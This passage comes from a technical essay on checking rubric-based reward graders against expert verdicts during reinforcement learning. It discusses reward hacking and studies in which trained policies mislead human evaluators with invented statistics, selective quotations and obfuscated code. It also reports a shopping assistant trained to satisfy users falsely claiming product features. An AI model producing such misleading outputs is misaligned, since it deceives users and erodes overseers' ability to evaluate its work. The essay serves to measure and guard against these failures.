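The subtraction assumes that drift changes agreement equally on old and new answers. There is good reason to doubt this, because differences in severity between people vary with what they are judging. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent and scored by a firm's reviewers against a fixed rubric. Two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays in the agent's speech but agreed closely on whether the video froze. The disagreements were mostly about matters of degree. An expert whose standard drifts may likewise change only some kinds of verdict.

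Suppose experts gradually stop accepting content that an answer only implies. They then disagree with the grader where they used to agree on 5% of anchor criteria, but on 14% of criteria at step 400, because the trained policy implies more of its content instead of stating it. The change in the experts' standard explains the whole 14-point fall in agreement, but subtracting the 5-point fall on the anchors still attributes 9 points to the grader.

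Anchors can also understate how much expert standards have shifted, because experts who remember their earlier verdicts tend to repeat them, even if they judge new answers more strictly. The correction is then too small, and too much of the disagreement is attributed to the grader. To limit this, a team can have experts grade a larger pool at step 0 and use a different part of it at each later checkpoint, so that no expert sees an anchor more than twice.

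Adding anchors from later checkpoints tests the assumption that drift is the same for all answers. At step 450, for example, experts can regrade some answers from steps 0 and 300. They must also have graded both sets at step 300, so that the two changes cover the same period. If agreement falls by 3 points on the step-0 answers and by 8 on the step-300 answers, drift depends on the kind of answer, and the step-300 anchors give the better correction for step 450.

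### What to hide from experts

Experts need the prompt, the answer and the rubric. The team should hide everything that might suggest a verdict:

- the training step, since experts may expect later answers to be better, or worse if they have heard about reward hacking
- the reward
- the grader's verdict, and its explanation, which could be persuasive even when the verdict is wrong
- other experts' verdicts
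- which answers are anchors, and whether the team selected a criterion because two graders disagreed about it.

Eshuijs and colleagues followed most of this when they checked an evaluation grader. Their three raters saw only the user's message and the response, without the model's name, the training step or the grader's score. But the raters had also written the paper and knew what the training was expected to do. Outside experts who don't know the hypothesis would provide a stronger check.

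In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to about four times their original length under the weak grader. Even with labels hidden, an expert who has seen a few short paragraphs and a few long documents full of headings can easily guess which came later. Eshuijs and colleagues had less of this problem because they capped responses at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

A team can test how well the blinding works by showing experts 100 new answers, half from step 0 and half from step 600, and asking them to guess which is which. This test should come after the main grading, so that the question doesn't make experts think about training steps while they grade. Random guessing would give between 40 and 60 correct about 95% of the time. If experts get 85 right, and sorting the answers by length gets 87 right, experts can probably tell the steps apart by length.

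Experts may be able to guess the training step without being biased by it. To measure the bias, a team could attach random step labels to a separate sample of answers, compare the verdicts under each label, and tell the experts afterwards that the labels were random. Any systematic difference would have to come from the label.

#### The cost of making answers look alike

If blinding is incomplete, the differences can be removed by shortening answers, stripping out headings or having a model rewrite everything in one style, but all of these can destroy what the experts are supposed to judge. Shortening may cut the sentence that meets a criterion or the false claim that breaks one. Stripping out headings may affect criteria about presentation, such as how clearly an answer states an emergency referral. A model that rewrites an answer may also repair a vague explanation or drop a mistake. And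 because the grader scored the original answers, the experts and the grader would be judging different texts.

It is safer to standardise only what lies outside the answer, such as the font, page width and file name. The team can also oversample long answers from early checkpoints and short ones from late checkpoints, which makes length a less reliable clue to the checkpoint. The team then corrects the error rates using the weights for uneven sampling described earlier.

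The grading form should stay the same throughout. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets were offensive or contained hate speech. They marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 33.8% under another arrangement. Redesigning the form halfway through a run could shift grades by a similar amount.

### Changing experts, double grading and new guidelines

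Changing reviewers partway through can create or hide a trend in the scores. In Zhang and Esposito's study, one reviewer scored alone from March until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of each batch. The colleague's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. The firm's raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the difference between reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month, so the new reviewer's scores had hidden nearly all of the agent's improvement.

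They could make this correction only because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one person score every batch and that two people score part of each. But one correction per person isn't enough, because the colleague was stricter overall yet reported fewer critical failures (2.0% compared with 5.0%). The gap between the reviewers' scores also varied by batch, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. If both reviewers had drifted together, overlap wouldn't have revealed it, so a study also needs anchors.

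In double grading, two experts judge the same criteria independently, which shows how much experts disagree at each checkpoint. A third expert can then adjudicate their disagreements. The adjudicator shouldn't see the grader's verdict, and the team should keep the experts' original verdicts and follow the same procedure at every checkpoint. If only the late checkpoints are adjudicated, their labels become more accurate than the early ones, and the grader's agreement with the labels may change for that reason alone.

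Teams on a tight budget sometimes review only the criteria where the expert and the grader disagree. This can raise measured agreement but never lower it. Suppose the two disagree on 120 of 1,000 criteria. If the review sides with the grader on 40 of those, agreement rises from 88% to 92%, but the review misses any mistakes that the expert and the grader share. A fair review also includes a random sample of the criteria where they agree.

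The evidence for telling experts when they seem too strict or too lenient is weak. *“On the same page”?* studied family doctors who examine in clinical assessments and found that feedback did not detectably reduce differences in severity. The examiners couldn't estimate their own severity accurately, and their estimates were worse after the feedback. So an expert's claim to have applied the same standard throughout is not good evidence that they did.

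Training can also change how severely graders score relative to one another. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), five people scored students' answers before and after a week of training on the rubric. On one question, the graders with the lowest and highest average scores before training had switched places afterwards. A single question proves little, and these were students grading statistics exercises, but a team that retrains its experts between checkpoints can't assume that their relative severity will stay the same.

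New guidelines are even riskier, because they change every expert's standard at once. Suppose experts keep asking whether "for safety" counts as an explanation, and after step 300 the team rules that it doesn't. Every later checkpoint will show more wrong passes, even if the grader and the policy don't change. Step-0 anchors will show some of this change but understate it if trained answers use such phrases more often.

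If the team finds a problem with the expert grading guidelines during a run, it should note the problem and keep the guidelines until the run ends, unless they are unusable. If it must change them, experts should regrade a random sample of outputs from every earlier checkpoint under the new guidelines. The team can then report a separate series for each set of guidelines and compare checkpoints only within a series.

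## Whether experts are misled by the outputs they re-grade

Re-validation judges the grader against experts' verdicts, so it works only if the experts can recognise bad answers. But training may make wrong answers more convincing to the experts as well as the grader. The two would then agree on wrong verdicts more often.

In this illustration, half of 1,000 criteria are truly met at both checkpoints, and neither the grader nor the experts ever mark a met criterion as unmet.

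| Grader | Expert | Truth | Step 0 | Step 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| met | met | met | 500 | 500 |
| met | met | not met | 20 | 200 |
| met | not met | not met | 80 | 50 |
| not met | not met | not met | 400 | 250 |

Agreement between the grader and the experts rises from 92% to 95%, and kappa from 0.84 to 0.88. The grader's false pass rate stays at 17% when measured against the experts (80 of 480, then 50 of 300), but rises from 20% to 50% when measured against the truth. The experts pass 70% of criteria at step 600, up from 52%, although the policy hasn't improved.

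Double grading and anchor responses would probably not detect that experts are being misled. A second expert who reads the same persuasive answer may make the same mistake, and anchors from step 0 don't include the new kind of answer.

### People's verdicts before and after training

The main evidence that training can mislead people comes from Wen and colleagues, who used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, another model of about the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

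Wen and colleagues used automated rewards as stand-ins for human judgment. For reading, they trained one policy against a general reward model, built from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another against a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

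Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model during a practice phase. For 250 questions per task, the remaining participants judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

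| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in outputs that evaluators accepted | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is the evaluators' false pass rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators of the task-specific reading policy ended up doing worse than chance, giving the wrong verdict more than half the time.

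Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators of the reading answers used their full three minutes before and after the policy was trained. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained policy (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy was trained, so the increase in average errors wasn't due to a few gullible people.

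The evaluators' written reasons suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, arguments for a wrong answer were often inconsistent, and one switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. Their reasoning about cause and effect was still faulty, but the faults were harder to spot.

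The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The code also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In a follow-up on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The policies became more accurate, and the evaluators' false pass rate rose much less. So the rise in the main experiment seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

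### The dispute over how the policies were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it gave the reading policy little chance of answering correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimate that about 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

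A later run repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. Both the policy and the reward model received the full passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the other changes but again cut the passage short for the policy and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, although the newer model or the new prompting was apparently enough to stop the decline.

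In their critique, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the wrong answers that their corrected policy still gives. They also didn't retrain the task-specific reading policy or the programming policy. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test this.

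Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people judging under time pressure can't check a long text either. They also argued that developers with modest computing budgets often have to cut long inputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice. The omission matters because the paper presents the misleading behaviour as a result of standard training practice.

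### What the result means for rubric grading

The bugs don't invalidate the human measurements, which showed that people accepted more wrong outputs after training. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect, at least when the policy has the information it needs and the reward model can check it.

When a criterion states the required content, such as "about 150 mEq over the first four hours", a rubric grader is better placed to judge an answer than a reward model without the passage. If the criterion only asks for "an accurate explanation", a grader without a source must rely on its own knowledge and may reward whatever sounds right. Vague criteria therefore make misleading answers more likely to spread.

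Training can produce a policy that makes false claims even when it has the correct information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant trained to satisfy users. When its instructions listed a desired feature as absent from a product, the assistant claimed the feature was there in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8% before training. When the instructions didn't mention the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A model classified these claims, and the experiment didn't test whether people believed them. In separate studies by Liang and colleagues, people barely agreed on whether a reply contained misleading rhetoric (an alpha of 0.03 to 0.18).

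Experts grading against a rubric would usually have more time and knowledge than the evaluators in the reading task. Those evaluators had three minutes to check a 5,000-token passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read, so they could check only part of it. They were also wrong more than 40% of the time before training, which makes them a poor standard for any grader. Some tricks that work on graders shouldn't work on experts. The grader in *OPD Before RL* gave full marks to an answer that described a derivation without giving one, and a physicist would probably notice that the derivation was missing.

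### How many errors experts miss

More time and knowledge help less than one might hope. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), reviewers checked 541 chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors, section by section, and GPT-5 checked the same sections. Medical experts then judged the cases where reviewers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Individual first reviewers had found only 21% of the errors, as measured against those expert judgments.

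| First reviewers | Errors found | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 9–14% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 19–26% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 29–44% |

The medical professionals found the fewest errors. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. This may explain the difference, but the groups judged different answers, which Cecil and Freedman didn't assign at random.

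The 21% is probably too low. The medical experts who made the final judgments sometimes counted faulty citations and missing information, which the first reviewers weren't told to look for. The experts also read comments from GPT-5 and the first reviewers before finishing, which could have swayed them. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but mainly because both nearly always found an error. Even so, 35% of the experts' initial judgments, made before they read any comments, reported a major error.

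Incomplete expert labels can also make a good grader look bad. When Cecil and Freedman used as their standard only the sections on which all first reviewers agreed, 2% of GPT-5's error flags appeared correct. Against labels that included the medical experts' judgments, 90% were correct. In re-validation, a grader that catches faults the experts miss would seem to fail outputs wrongly, and a team might replace it with a worse one.

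Doctors also miss errors when a patient's safety would be at stake. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to address it adequately, and the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. A grader with a rubric has a more specific task than answering messages, but these drafts were short and the reviewers were qualified.

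Experts can also miss errors outside their area of expertise. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. An AI system flagged the mistake.

Some of these failures may come from judging by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate model errors, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and found verification overwhelming. Answers could therefore become easier to accept if they grow longer and more formal during training. But none of these studies compared how the same experts graded answers from early and late checkpoints, so it is unknown whether experts miss more errors as rubric training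 goes on.

### Sources and smaller units to check

The simplest precaution is to give experts something to check outputs against. A reference answer only has to be paid for once per prompt and can be reused for every checkpoint. Experts can also look up claims in guidelines or textbooks, ideally ones they find themselves, since the sources an answer cites may be selective or invented. Reviewers who had to find a source had higher detection rates, which is encouraging, but randomly assigning experts to work with or without sources would give much stronger evidence.

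Reference answers need checking too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers commonly use as references for medical consultations. Each differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies per note, depending on the collection.

Experts should also judge small pieces of an answer. In Cecil and Freedman's data, reviewers' ratings of whole answers were only loosely correlated with the share of sections with errors (−0.39). Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section. A rubric already divides the task into criteria, but one criterion can cover several claims. Asking experts to mark the sentence that meets each criterion would make it harder for them to pass an answer based on a general impression.

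The best evidence on missing content comes from models. Fox and colleagues tested eight model judge designs, and none flagged notes with missing facts reliably more often than complete ones. Detection improved when a model listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Two versions of this method caught 25% and 37% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones, respectively. People may gain less from such a list, because the physicians who reviewed patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

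Models can also suggest claims for experts to check, but their suggestions vary in quality. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used models to compare claims with clinical guidelines, and only about half of the claims the models rejected were wrong. Agreement between two such models had a kappa of 0.51. Experts therefore have to verify each suggestion.

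Even specialists can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A team that uses model suggestions should record each expert's verdict before and after showing the suggestion, and keep both.

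### An untimed second review

A second review can estimate how many faults the first experts missed. It matters most for criteria that both the grader and the expert passed, because comparing their verdicts would not reveal an error they both missed. In 35 sections of Cecil and Freedman's data, an altered prompt should have introduced an error, but neither the first reviewers nor GPT-5 found one.

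At each checkpoint, a team could give 100 randomly chosen criteria of this kind to a small panel of experts with sources and no time limit. In the opening illustration, if the panel made no mistakes, it would find about 4 unmet criteria at step 0 and 29 at step 600, a difference far too large to be chance. Assuming 10 minutes per criterion and $150 an hour, each reviewer would cost $2,500 per checkpoint.

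The panel's verdicts can still be wrong. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers who judged the same disputed sections for Cecil and Freedman disagreed on 27% of them. The medical experts said in 12% of their initial judgments that they would need to do more research. A panel should be allowed to answer "can't tell", and the team should report how often it did.

### Planted errors

To test experts against a known truth, the team takes answers from each checkpoint, changes one claim in each so that a criterion is no longer met, and mixes the altered answers into the normal batches. In the bicarbonate answer, 150 mEq over four hours could become 450. An expert who then marks the dosing criterion as met has missed the error. The team can also run the frozen grader on the altered answers to measure its false pass rate on planted errors without relying on any expert.

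Dong and colleagues used this method to test whether experts would notice wrong AI scores. They changed 34 of the scores shown to 12 raters by at least two points on a five-point scale, and later excluded 8 that were not valid tests. The raters caught 44% of the remaining 26 and objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so detection rates are comparable across checkpoints only if the planted errors are equally serious at each one.

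Planting a clean error takes care. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Omissions and false statements should also have separate detection rates. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. AI reviewers together caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Human experts may tend to miss different kinds of errors, which a single overall rate would hide.

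A team needs about 82 planted errors per checkpoint to detect a fall in the experts' detection rate from 80% to 60%, based on the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. If five experts split these errors, each gets 16 or 17, which is enough to identify someone who misses nearly everything but too few to rank the others. The team should leave the answers with planted errors out of its main results.

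If experts rarely fail a criterion that is met, their detection rate $d$ gives a rough correction:

$$\text{criteria truly not met} = \frac{\text{criteria experts fail}}{d}$$

At step 600 in the opening illustration, experts fail 300 criteria. They catch 60% of faults, so 300/0.6 = 500 criteria are actually unmet, and the experts miss 200 of them. The grader passes every criterion the experts pass, so it passes those 200 as well as 50 of the 300 that the experts fail. Its actual false pass rate is 250/500, or 50%.

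The correction is accurate only if experts catch planted and real errors at the same rate. If they caught 90% of the planted errors but still only 60% of the real ones, the estimated false pass rate would be 25%, half the true figure. Real errors may well be harder to catch late in training, because the surviving errors are those that earned reward. A high detection rate on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that experts are catching the policy's own errors. If that rate falls while agreement rises, there is strong reason to distrust the rise in agreement.

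## When grader and expert agree but the rubric misses the fault

Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question again. It applies the formula, recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, explains why the first correction is partial and warns against overcorrecting. It then advises running the bicarbonate through the same drip as the patient's calcium, where the two would form solid particles. The grader and the expert agree on all seven criteria, and the answer earns full reward. No criterion mentions calcium, so the expert has nowhere to record the mistake.

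The checks described so far measure whether the grader applies the rubric as experts do. Like the grader, experts who grade only the listed criteria can't fail an answer for a fault the rubric omits, even if they see it clearly. If training makes such faults more common, answers can get worse while agreement stays high and the false pass rate stays low.

### The same answers judged with and without a rubric

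Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults in their medical run with the strong grader, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. A panel of three models compared the final policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the final policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

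In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger grader reduced the drop in overall rating but didn't eliminate it. Across the four main runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. The reversal was milder on HealthBench. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the base model on 57% of prompts without a tie, and the average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

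However, the instructions for judging without a rubric favored concise answers. They listed conciseness as one of the five qualities and told the models to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues found that such wording strongly affected win rates. One of their trained policies beat the base model on 20.7% of medical prompts under these instructions and on 88.6% under a different set. Their policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward won only 3.1% under the first set, which reproduces the reversal, but they don't report its result under the second.

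### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are at fault. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong, bloated or irrelevant. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that reward the presence of something (a fact, a disclaimer, a style) carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%.

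| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
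| Is correct when checked | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any answer, rose by 35 points, while specific claims, which make up half the weight and usually require knowledge, rose by 13. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a policy trained to follow instructions, which improved most on style, phrasing and format criteria but still failed some factual ones.

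On HealthBench, whose rubrics include more penalties, 76.1% of the weight rewards presence and 22.5% does not. The milder reversal on HealthBench fits the explanation. But Mahmoud and colleagues never changed a rubric and retrained, so they showed that presence-heavy rubrics and falling quality occurred together, but not that the rubrics caused the decline.

### How a weighted sum can hide a missed decision

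*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and explains it differently. After training on medical rubrics, its policy's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria (its "coverage") rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the held-out physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both sets, so the scores moved in opposite directions because the criteria measure different things. The held-out criteria assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user and states it clearly. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both held-out criteria that applied.

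This happens because a weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that never recommends a dose but meets every other criterion and mentions the risks of overcorrection scores 17/22, or 0.77. A short answer that applies the formula correctly, shows the calculation and recommends 150 mEq over four hours, but includes nothing else, scores 15/22, or 0.68, so training would favour the answer without a dose.

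The criteria can be split into two groups, with an answer earning a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. The four criteria about calculating and giving the dose form one group, worth 16 points, and the other three form another, worth 7. The answer without a dose then drops to 7/23, or 0.30, and the short answer gets 16/23, or 0.70.

The researchers first tested the incentive without training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them with the rubric reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1 points by which a paraphrase changed it. With the same criteria in groups, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. Grouping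 therefore removed the reward for naming items without analysis but barely changed the penalty for omitting the key recommendation. Perhaps most of these answers already failed the group that contained the key recommendation, so deleting it could not lower their scores further.

They then retrained the policy with different ways of combining the criteria, three times each:

| Reward | Coverage | Score on held-out criteria |
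| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The single overall score recovered slightly more, but it isolates the effect of aggregation less well, because a grader that gives one score can also consider faults the rubric doesn't list. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help.

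The rubric criteria can also be used to select good answers, not only as a training reward. A model fine-tuned on a public set of responses, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric, reached 66.3 on the held-out criteria, well above the untrained model.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

The two explanations are compatible, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has evidence for both. In a further experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the scores on the held-out criteria.

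| | Weighted sum | One overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| One criterion added | 34.2 | 44.1 |

Adding a criterion for the missing quality gained about 8 points, and changing the aggregation gained about 10. Together they recovered almost two-thirds of the loss. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the held-out criteria, so it is an unusually well-targeted fix. But its gain supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that omissions matter, since it helped even under an ordinary weighted sum.

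Ryu and colleagues had less success with the same idea. They added two criteria to each medical rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. The trained policy's win rate against the base model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving more weight to existing criteria about things to avoid raised it to 8.5%.

Weight may explain part of the difference. The criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* accounted for between a sixth and a third of the reward under the weighted sum, while two criteria of average weight among thirty would account for about 6%. Most long answers probably also fail a yes-or-no criterion that requires every part to be necessary. If all the answers in a GRPO group fail it, the criterion gives the better ones no advantage.

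Ryu and colleagues got better results by measuring the same faults in more detail. They split each answer into sentences, calculated the share that were both necessary and correct, and combined this share with the rubric score using a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. The win rate rose to 68.0%, and answers were less than half as long as under the ordinary reward. A simple average, which lets a high number offset a low one, produced a higher share of necessary and correct sentences (55% compared with 53%) but lowered rubric coverage. In this case, measuring the fault in detail and giving it a large share of the reward apparently mattered more than preventing one score from offsetting the other.

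*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is better evidence about causes than Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, because it changed one part of the reward at a time and repeated each run. It shows that aggregation contributes to the loss in medicine, but not that it is the whole cause, since no version of the reward in these tables brought the score back to the untrained model's 54.1. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost on a separate test of focus and relevance.

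All these studies used models as judges, and in some fields the judges disagreed about whether training had done harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers blind, without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
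| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The science result is informative because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged each quality of the answers separately. It rated at most 1% of the trained answers it preferred as free of redundancy, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It identified the padding but gave more weight to the extra completeness. Experts could differ from one another in the same way, so an overall preference needs to come with reasons. Nobody seems to have run the comparison with experts, so it is unknown which of the two models they would side with.

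### What to add to the grading form

Educators have long argued over whether to grade by criteria or by overall judgment. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that fixed criteria often miss special characteristics of a piece of work that a properly managed overall judgment can capture. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) reported a similar problem in clinical exams in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, although later research has been more favorable to checklists.

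Checklist scores and overall ratings can differ considerably. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between them across 144 performances. The checklist's poor reliability explains some of that gap, but *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* warns that overall ratings are open to subjectivity and bias. This is a reason to collect both when re-validating a grader.

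The two judgments should come from different experts if possible. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole, and those who used the written criteria mostly did so afterwards, to check or justify a grade. An expert who fills in both parts of a form may also adjust one to fit the other. Separate overall ratings can be as reliable as checklist scores. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, had examiners score some medical students with checklists and others with a single rating per exam station, and found the two methods equally reliable.

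A team could add three steps to the expert grading at each checkpoint:

1. An expert who hasn't seen the rubric rates the answer from 1 to 7 overall, then separately for correctness, completeness, relevance and conciseness. The same expert marks every fault in the text and notes how serious it is.
2. A different expert judges the rubric criteria as before.
3. A third person matches each marked fault to the rubric, recording whether a criterion covers it and, if so, whether the answer failed that criterion.

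If only one expert is available per answer, that expert should give the overall rating before seeing the rubric. The anchor responses also need overall ratings, because experts' general standards can drift just as their verdicts on individual criteria can. The extra series of ratings can use a smaller sample, because a fall in average quality is easier to detect than a change in error rates.

The third step shows which explanation applies to a given run. In the calcium example, no criterion covers the fault, so the rubric needs a new one. If experts keep marking missing doses, and the answers fail the dose criterion but still earn high rewards, the rubric already covers the fault and the problem is in the weights or the sum. If a criterion covers the fault but experts still marked it as met, its wording may be too loose, or the second expert may have missed the fault.

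### Telling grader error from rubric error

Reward can rise in any of four situations. In every row of the illustration below, the grader's average score rises from 50% to 70%, the criteria have equal weight, and the grader never fails a criterion that experts pass.

| Diagnosis | False pass rate | Criteria experts pass | Experts' overall rating | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither error is growing | 17% → 17% | 40% → 64% | 4.5 → 5.2 | Keep the reward as it is |
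| Grader error | 17% → 50% | 40% → 40% | 4.5 → 4.5 | Change the grader or its prompt, and keep the rubric |
| Rubric error | 17% → 17% | 40% → 64% | 4.5 → 3.8 | Add criteria, or change the weights or how they combine |
| Both errors | 17% → 38% | 40% → 52% | 4.5 → 3.8 | Repair the rubric, then validate a grader on it |

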